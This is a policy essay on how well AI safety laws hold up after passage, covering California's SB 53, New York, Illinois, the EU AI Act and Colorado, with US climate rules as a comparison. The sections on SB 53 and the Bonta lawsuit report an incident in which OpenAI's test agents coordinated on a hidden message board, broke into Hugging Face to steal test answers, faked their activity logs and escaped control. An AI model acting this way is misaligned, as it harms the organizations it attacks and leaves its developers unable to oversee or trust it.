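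SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so breaking a published promise can now be illegal. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Under those terms, the law would allow a change like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop promising a pause. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

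### New York's law, rewritten after signature

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model, review them every year and disclose safety incidents within 72 hours. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* puts the maximum penalty at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

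Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. In her approval memo, she described the agreed changes and wrote, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Lawmakers introduced the amending bill on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27.

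The amendments replaced much of New York's RAISE Act with California's wording. The original covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The new version applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could meet the old test but fall outside the new one. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

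New York's law still differs from California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, against 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that the amendments introduced requirements on who owns a developer. They also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules under the act. The office can update a requirement without a new statute, which could help the law keep up with the technology but could also let a later head of the department loosen the rules.

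### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois's law adds to the California model by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. California had dropped the same requirement twice, first with the veto of SB 1047 and then in the amendments to SB 53. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reports that the Illinois House voted unanimously for the bill on May 27. Governor JB Pritzker announced the same day that he would sign it.

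Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that disclosures to the state and whistleblower protections start on January 1, 2027, but developers have until January 1, 2028 to meet the framework and audit duties. Opponents therefore have almost 18 months from the signing to seek changes before the audit duty, the law's most distinctive, applies to anyone.

| Measure | Signed | Main duties start | Yearly outside audit | Maximum penalty |
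|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | Yes, from 2026 | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 (California) | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | No | $1 million |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 1, 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027 and January 1, 2028 | Yes, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

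Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that only the Illinois attorney general can enforce that state's law.

Lawmakers quoted by Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois, estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, thinks the three states' laws are now similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere. Because the laws overlap, if California repealed SB 53, a developer would still have to publish a framework for New York and, from 2028, for Illinois. However, Congress could displace all three laws at once.

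### Dilution before and after enactment

A law's durability should be judged only by the duties it loses after it passes. California made most of its cuts before passage, to get a bill signed, so no company had ever been subject to the duties that were removed. Those cuts are good evidence of how much safety advocates could get from the legislature, but no evidence of whether California keeps the laws it makes.

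New York's RAISE Act is harder to classify, but it fits better as a law diluted before enactment than as one diluted afterward. Its final text dates from March 2026, when the state rewrote the statute about 14 weeks after Governor Hochul signed it. Hochul would not have signed without the agreement to rewrite it, and none of the original duties had taken effect. Counting it as a statute diluted after enactment would make state laws look less durable than they have been. Colorado, which rewrote its AI act two years after enacting it, is a clearer example of that.

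Anthropic also supported SB 53. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, has since publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. A company that has already written a framework loses little if the law stays, and it might even prefer that its competitors have to write one.

As of December 5, 2026, SB 53's duties had applied for only 338 days, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. All three governors who signed the laws were still in office, but Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and his successor will be the first governor to oversee SB 53 without having signed it. The first official evidence of how the law works is also due that month, when California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

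### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

SB 53 did badly in its one large test so far, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test the company had given them. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board set up by other agents, and that 700 joined the attack.

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that, in the state's view, OpenAI did not have to report the hack. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack on Hugging Face had not caused any. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior".

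Snow's conclusion is open to question on that fourth point. According to Mission Local, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. A state office reading the law broadly could have argued that OpenAI had to report the incident, but it would still have had to show that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased.

SB 1047 had a looser definition. It covered any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt, through, for example, a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of the developer's controls. Wiener told Mission Local that it would have covered the hack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the wording supports him. California's lawmakers had bargained away a clause that they turned out to need within a year of passing the law.

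A reporting duty would have given the state its own account of what happened, though it would not have stopped the agents. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside researchers, whose access was on OpenAI's terms. The researchers agreed to look at only 18 days of activity and not to examine how well OpenAI responded.

Compliance with the rest of SB 53 is also uncertain. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". In response to such criticism, a spokesperson for Newsom said the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed.

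### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the hack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on November 16.

He did so under older laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. California adopted its Civil Code in 1872. The caption does not cite SB 53, and Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, also gives public nuisance and unfair competition as the grounds. SB 53 could still be used in the case, because the Unfair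 Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices and courts let plaintiffs use violations of other statutes to prove one.

The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further accusation that the company obstructed the investigation by handing over little besides public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had been working constructively with Bonta's office.

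Some of these allegations closely match duties in SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about managing catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Bonta still had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. He wants a court order that makes OpenAI change how it tests models, but SB 53 offers him a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. SB 53 also excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

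Four advocacy groups invoked the same statute in a complaint dated November 12. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants and describes a series of incidents in which AI agents got into or tried to get into other organizations' systems.

If Bonta wins, general laws not written for AI will have restrained a frontier developer more than SB 53, the statute that safety advocates spent two years on. It is too early to know whether he will. Public nuisance is a flexible concept, but a court may be unwilling to extend it to software testing. Even so, the suit weakens the case for judging state policy only by whether SB 53 survives.

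### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

Congress first came close to overriding state AI laws before SB 53 passed. In May 2025 the House approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters chose a budget bill because senators cannot filibuster one.

Senate rules require each provision in a budget reconciliation bill to be mainly about money, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the ban on state AI laws as a condition on federal broadband funding. He then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years. Blackburn backed out soon afterward and moved to strike the whole provision. On July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

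Opposition to the moratorium was less complete than the count suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once it was clear that he had lost. But the moratorium would have taken power from the states without setting federal rules instead, which made it easy for Republicans who cared about child safety or states' rights to join the Democrats against it.

In November, supporters tried again to override state AI laws by adding a provision to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. California Attorney General Bonta was one of 36 state attorneys general from both parties who wrote to Congress to oppose the provision, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left it out of the bill.

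### Why an executive order cannot repeal a state law

Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025, after Congress had failed to act. Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties override state law. An executive order is none of these, and Congress has passed no statute that lets the president cancel state rules on AI development. State officials don't work for the president, so he can't tell them to stop enforcing their own laws.

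The president can instruct federal officials, but the order's litigation task force has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or a federal law already forbids a particular state law. One of the order's theories is that state AI laws unlawfully regulate commerce between states. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, including pigs raised outside California.

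A First Amendment challenge may be a more serious threat to SB 53, because most of the law's requirements make companies publish information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content. SB 53's reports are more technical, and a court might see them as ordinary safety disclosures. Developers that support the law are also unlikely to challenge it.

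The order does not seem to have deterred other states. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer. Both states acted despite any risk to their broadband funding.

### The House draft of June 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered something closer to a compromise between opponents of state AI laws and safety advocates. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them.

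The draft would have put much of SB 53 into federal law. It used the same $500 million revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk, and required developers to publish similar frameworks. Its maximum penalty was higher, at $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

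Whether this would have been a reversal depends on what one wants to preserve. The state laws would have lost their force, but most of their duties would have continued, in more states and with a larger penalty. The bigger loss would have been the states' power to add to those duties. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the existing floor into a "federal ceiling". Three years is a long time in this field, since California's definition of an incident had gone out of date within a year.

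The draft's wording might also have allowed Bonta's lawsuit to proceed, because nuisance and unfair competition laws apply to every business and so do not "specifically" regulate the development of AI. A federal law written like this would displace the states' new AI statutes but leave these older, general laws in force.

Safety groups attacked the override at once, even those that liked other parts of the bill. Carson's organization had already started advertising in Trahan's home state to pressure her to oppose any ban on state AI laws. The bill was a discussion draft, published to collect reactions before its introduction.

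### The Senate talks and the position in December 2026

By September a small group of senators was discussing a larger deal that would have overridden state AI laws in return for federal safety rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the talks among Cruz, Republican majority leader John Thune, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would have required developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court.

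These terms went well beyond SB 53 and were closer to the ban on dangerous releases that Newsom had vetoed in 2024. A safety advocate could reasonably have preferred them to the three state laws combined. But the senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests, and they had not published any text. Cruz had canceled one committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

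Supporters of overriding state laws offered more in exchange with each attempt in Congress. In 2025 they offered no federal safety rules, in June 2026 they offered roughly California's rules, and in September they offered a power to block models. None of these attempts passed. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill was still pending in Congress in mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

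On December 4, 2026, Transformer described three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, one of them by Trahan. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws. SB 53 provides for such a federal standard by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule at least as strict as California's own.

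## Duties postponed after enactment in the EU and Colorado

Like Illinois's frontier AI law, the EU's AI Act and Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems left long gaps between passage and application. Lawmakers in both places postponed duties, and Colorado then replaced its law before it had applied.

Colorado's law was aimed mainly at discrimination rather than AI safety, but it is a good test of how a statute erodes. The AI Act also deals mostly with everyday uses of AI, but it has separate duties for the most capable models, which safety advocates cared about most.

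### The AI Act's timetable

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added those rules in negotiations that overlapped with the rise of ChatGPT. The act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages up to August 2027.

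| Part of the act | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models, with extra ones for systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged, but generators already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
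| High-risk systems that stand alone, as in hiring, education or credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the original act | December 2, 2026 |

Much of the EU AI Act consists of duties for high-risk systems. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, let people oversee it, and show that it meets the requirements before putting it on the market.

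### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on November 19, 2025. Mondaq reports that negotiators had expected to agree in late April 2026 but were still arguing over product-safety rules. They reached a deal in May, and Parliament and the Council approved it in June. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that the July 24 publication came "at the very last minute". The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. It took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the act itself.

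The postponement will have a lasting effect on some products because the act exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved this cutoff along with the start dates. According to its preamble, if a company sells one unit before the cutoff, later units of the same type and model are exempt too.

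Under the original timetable, a hiring tool launched in March 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. Under the new one, it may never have to comply if its design stays largely the same. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The amendment also narrowed some duties. Companies once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support staff in learning about it. Lawmakers moved AI in machinery mostly out of the act and into the EU's machinery law. The Commission can limit some high-risk duties where other product-safety laws give equal protection.

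Other changes strengthened the act. Besides adding the new bans, lawmakers gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the act on general-purpose models, more control over products that companies build on their own models. The office can inspect business premises and impose daily penalties in cases involving those products. National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause on AI regulation. The high-risk rules count as diluted, but the act as a whole remains in force.

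### The reasons for the delay and the objections

The amendment's preamble gives two main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The first is that technical standards were late. A standard turns a broad requirement, such as "accuracy", into steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check. Without them, each company would have had to guess what compliance meant and spend more on it.

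EU governments were also late in setting up their supervision, which was due by August 2, 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which body would be their contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

These were real problems, but governments had caused one of them by missing their own deadline. In the Council, they then approved a delay that was justified partly by that failure. There is no sign that they missed the deadline on purpose, but officials who dislike a law could prepare for it slowly and then cite the lack of preparation as a reason to postpone it.

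Digital rights groups attacked the wider package of amendments as a rollback of fundamental rights while the Commission was preparing it in 2025. According to the preamble, the changes simplify the act "without reducing the level of protection". That is hard to accept for the period of the delay, because someone wrongly rejected by a hiring system in early 2027 will have fewer protections than the 2024 act provided for, and a later start date will not restore them.

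Lawmakers could have answered part of this objection by postponing only the duties that depended on missing standards. Instead, they postponed all the high-risk requirements. They did at least set fixed dates, so any further delay will need another amendment.

### The duties on the most capable models

The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and SB 53. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

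The Digital Omnibus did not change these duties or the Commission's power to enforce them. It did make a small change to the code of practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply. The Commission still assesses whether such a code is adequate, but it can no longer approve one through a formal legal act.

The official reasons for delay did not apply to this part of the act. The code of practice already existed, so developers did not have to wait for standards, and the AI Office could enforce the duties without relying on 27 national authorities. The duties also fell on only a few companies. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code, though Meta had not.

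The Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under the duties until August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. The AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, far more than SB 53 allows.

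The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient.

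The act may have a gap like the one in SB 53. It exempts research and testing on a model before its release, and the agents had escaped during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption puts the testing outside the office's authority. If they are right, the duties could survive intact and still not cover the kind of event that most alarmed their supporters.

By late November the Commission had begun another round of questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up the questions, if necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

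The office also has limited staff. Soares puts the number at 34 for regulation and compliance and 38 for AI safety, and the Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Trump has threatened the EU for fining American technology companies under other laws. A shortage of staff or fear of retaliation could leave these duties unenforced even if the text of the law stays the same.

The EU AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models have lasted well so far. By December 5, 2026, they had applied for 490 days, longer than Biden's executive order on AI was in force, and the Commission had been able to enforce them for 125 of those days.

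### Colorado's law before it could start

Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. It covered AI systems that made or substantially influenced important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing, education and health care. The act required developers of these systems and businesses that used them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It also required the businesses to assess each system's impact every year.

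Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but expressed "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). He urged lawmakers to revise it before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, which strongly encouraged opponents to seek changes. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that they argued the law was too broad, would burden local businesses that adopted AI, and left companies unsure how to comply.

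The law then lost its force in stages:

1. Lawmakers tried to amend it in their regular 2025 session and failed. In a special session that August, they agreed only to move the start to June 30, 2026. Polis signed the delay on August 28, according to Government Technology.
2. In December 2025, Trump's order against state AI laws criticized Colorado's act by name. In April 2026, xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case.
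3. Enterprise DNA, a training company, dates a federal magistrate judge's order pausing enforcement to April 27. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, writes that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer. Neither describes a ruling on whether the law was constitutional.
4. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed the act and put a narrower one in its place, starting on January 1, 2027.

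Lawmakers had been trying to rewrite the act long before the lawsuits, which probably added urgency. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says that worries about overregulation led to the bipartisan committee that produced the new text, and cites the EU's agreement to delay the AI Act as a sign of those worries. The EU reached that agreement in the same month as Colorado's rewrite, too late to have prompted the committee. The agreement could still have helped the bill's supporters argue that even Europe was delaying its rules.

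The new law drops the yearly impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care that automated systems don't discriminate. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, companies must still keep records and tell people when automated systems help make important decisions about them. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

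The 2024 act was law for almost two years without binding anyone. Biden's executive order was in force for less time, but it had more practical effect because agencies carried out much of it.

### Where Colorado's replacement stands

The replacement could be delayed too. Weiser's office published draft rules for it on October 6, 2026 and held a hearing on October 26. The draft kept the start date of January 1, 2027. In a letter titled *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve more months after the final rules come out. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar objections from technology and banking groups.

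Weiser's office had offered a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw objected that such a statement doesn't bind later decisions. The objection is fair, particularly because Weiser's last term ends in January 2027, days after the law is due to take effect, and his successor could enforce it more strictly or hardly at all.

xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's new law adds further uncertainty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the suit could delay the law, and Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) described enforcement as still suspended in October. But as of November 20, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) was still telling companies to prepare for January 1.

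### Why a delayed start weakens a law

As soon as a law passes, a business can estimate what it will spend on lawyers and documentation, and what it might lose by withdrawing a product. The people who would benefit usually can't foresee their gain. A job applicant doesn't know that software will wrongly reject her in two years, so she has no reason to write to a legislator today. In the period before the law's duties apply, its opponents are therefore organized and most of its future beneficiaries are not.

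This balance can shift once duties apply. Companies have already paid to comply, so they save less from repeal and may not want competitors to escape the same expense. Auditors and compliance staff earn their living from the rules, and some people have used their new rights and would notice losing them. This policy feedback helps some laws survive, but a law that has not taken effect has had little chance to produce it.

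Opponents also have a natural moment to act as the start date approaches. Freitas-Groff credits fading attention with keeping policies in place, but a deadline renews the attention of affected businesses. They can also ask for a delay, which legislators can grant without saying that they oppose the law's aims. In Colorado, the first delay allowed another legislative session in which to replace the act.

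The EU's record partly fits this account. The duties on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year when the amendment passed, and lawmakers left them unchanged while postponing the high-risk duties, which had not begun. But the transparency duties and the Commission's enforcement powers had not begun either, and lawmakers mostly kept their start dates. A gap between enactment and application gives opponents time to seek a postponement, but they still need an argument that lawmakers accept. In the EU, they could point to missing standards only for the high-risk duties.

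The high-risk rules might have met more resistance than the systemic-risk rules even with an earlier start. They would apply to a very large number of businesses in many industries, while the systemic-risk rules apply to a few AI developers, most of which had already written safety frameworks.

Delays can benefit a law as well as its opponents. Companies need time to comply, regulators need time to hire staff, and a rule that takes effect before they are ready can lose credibility. A later start can also win over a doubtful legislator or governor. Polis had reservations about Colorado's act but signed it more than 20 months before it was due to take effect. He might have vetoed one that took effect at once.

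## Environmental rules across changes of administration

American climate policy is an older test of the same instruments. Since 2009, presidents and Congress have tried to reduce greenhouse gas emissions through an international agreement, agency rules, tax credits and a voluntary label. The presidency changed parties in 2017, 2021 and 2025. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did much of the work under the Clean Air Act, a 1970 statute that lets it limit pollution from vehicles, factories and power plants.

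### Three rules for power plants

The EPA issued the Clean Power Plan in August 2015, under President Obama. The plan aimed to cut the power industry's carbon dioxide emissions to 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030, partly by shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. In February 2016, before any plant had to comply, the Supreme Court suspended the plan while the courts decided whether it was legal.

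The courts never ruled on the plan's legality while it existed. After Trump took office in 2017, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to EPA rules, put the case on hold while the agency reconsidered the plan. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2017), two judges agreed to a further pause but pointed out that the law obliged EPA to regulate greenhouse gases, and that the plan's suspension and the pause together relieved it of that duty "for the indefinite future". By June 2018, according to *West Virginia v. EPA* (2018), both EPA and the plan's challengers had urged the court not to examine the plan's legality.

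EPA repealed the plan in June 2019 and replaced it with a much weaker rule. The D.C. Circuit struck down the replacement on January 19, 2021, the day before Biden took office. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *West Virginia v. EPA* in June 2022. It held that EPA could not base its limits on shifting generation to cleaner sources, because Congress had not clearly given the agency a power of such economic importance. Lawyers call this principle the major questions doctrine.

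Biden's EPA wrote a third rule in 2024 to fit within that decision. ABC News' *What to know as EPA announces repeal of power plant emissions limits* (2026) reports that the rule required existing coal plants and new gas plants to cut 90 percent of their carbon pollution with methods such as carbon capture. A plant can make these changes at its own site. The Climate Litigation Database records that the D.C. Circuit saw no major-questions problem and refused to suspend the rule.

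The rule's late deadlines helped it in court. Plants had until 2030 or 2032 to comply, so the D.C. Circuit judges in *West Virginia v. EPA* did not think the challengers needed urgent protection. They added that suspending the rule would not help companies plan, since the deadlines might return once the case ended. But the same deadlines left time for an election and a full repeal before any plant had to install equipment.

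The court heard arguments in December 2024. In February 2025, before ruling, it paused the case at the new administration's request, according to E&E News' *Court pauses power plant climate rule case at EPA’s request*. EPA repealed most of the rule on September 14, 2026.

That was 602 days after Trump's inauguration, but he revoked the 2023 AI order on his first day. The slower procedure kept the text of the power-plant rule in place longer, but no plant had to cut its emissions in the meantime, and none of the three rules ever forced an existing plant to cut them. The industry still surpassed the Clean Power Plan's 2030 target by 2019, mostly because gas, wind and solar power had become cheaper.

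### The endangerment finding

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. EPA concluded in December 2009 that six of them endanger public health and welfare. OPB's *Trump’s EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change* (2026) calls this endangerment finding the legal basis of nearly all climate regulation under the act.

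The finding lasted 16 years, including the whole of Trump's first term. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) dates the final repeal to February 12, 2026. The same action ended all greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. Harvard EELP, the university's environmental and energy law program, lists EPA's grounds:

- The act does not cover pollutants without direct local or regional effects.
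- Emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone.
- Regulating those emissions is costly and futile.

The first ground could make the repeal much more durable than an ordinary change of policy. If EPA had only said that the costs were too high, a later administration could reach the opposite conclusion and write new standards. But if the courts agree that Congress never gave EPA the power, later administrations could not regulate greenhouse gases under the act unless Congress granted it. Trump's EPA may therefore achieve something close to an amendment of the statute through an agency rule.

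EPA is now extending the argument to power plants. Along with the September repeal, it proposed removing every remaining greenhouse gas limit on plants that burn fossil fuels, arguing that the act gives it no authority over their effect on the global climate. EPA (2026) estimates that the repeal will save up to $310 billion. The proposal would save only $370 million over 20 years, so its main value is probably as a legal precedent. CBS News' *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* (2026) cites sources who said the September action could stop future administrations from regulating these emissions.

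The strategy could also backfire, because a defeat in court would confirm the power that EPA wants to disclaim. Twenty-four states, about a dozen cities and counties, and health and environmental groups are suing to overturn the repeal of the endangerment finding. West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states asked to join the case on EPA's side. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused on October 5 to suspend the repeal during the case and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their briefs. The case was still pending in late November.

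Businesses are also divided over the repeal. A trade association for electric transport sued to overturn it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, opposed suspending it, even though its members had built cars to federal greenhouse gas standards since the 2012 model year.

The challengers also object to EPA's procedure, saying the agency based its claim of futility on modeling it did after public comments had closed. EPA's proposal had relied on a report by five outside scientists to argue that climate science was too uncertain. In January 2026, a federal court ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law on open and balanced advisory committees when it set up that group. Harvard EELP does not list the uncertainty argument among the grounds for the final repeal.

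If EPA wins and no longer has authority over companies' emissions, federal nuisance suits over them might return, Harvard EELP notes. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked such a suit against power companies because Congress had given EPA the job of regulating those emissions. New suits would resemble California's nuisance case against OpenAI.

### In and out of the Paris Agreement

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target and reports on its progress. President Obama brought the United States into the agreement in 2016 on his own authority, without asking the Senate to approve it as a treaty.

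Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Countries could not give notice of withdrawal until the agreement had been in force for three years, and the notice took another year to take effect. The United States therefore left on November 4, 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Biden started the process of rejoining on his first day in office, and the country rejoined on February 19, 2021, 107 days after leaving. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office. This time only the one-year wait applied, and the United States left on January 27, 2026.

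The notice period kept the United States in the Paris Agreement for nearly all of Trump's first term, but his administration stopped pursuing the American emissions target in 2017. The main practical benefit of the notice period was that Biden could easily restore membership.

In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, on which the Paris Agreement depends. The Senate's approval of that treaty did not stop him from acting alone. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin without another Senate vote.

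### Old rules under an old statute

Congress has not substantially rewritten the regulatory core of the Clean Air Act since 1990. Some rules under it have been much more stable than the carbon limits.

The Clean Air Act lists mercury compounds as hazardous pollutants, and EPA limited mercury from power plants in 2012. By 2018 power companies had spent more than $18 billion to comply, and their trade groups asked Trump's EPA to leave the limits alone. The agency withdrew the legal finding behind the limits but kept the limits themselves. Biden's EPA restored the finding and tightened the limits in 2024. In February 2026, EPA repealed the 2024 amendments but kept the 2012 limits, and it expected the repeal to save $670 million (EPA, 2026).

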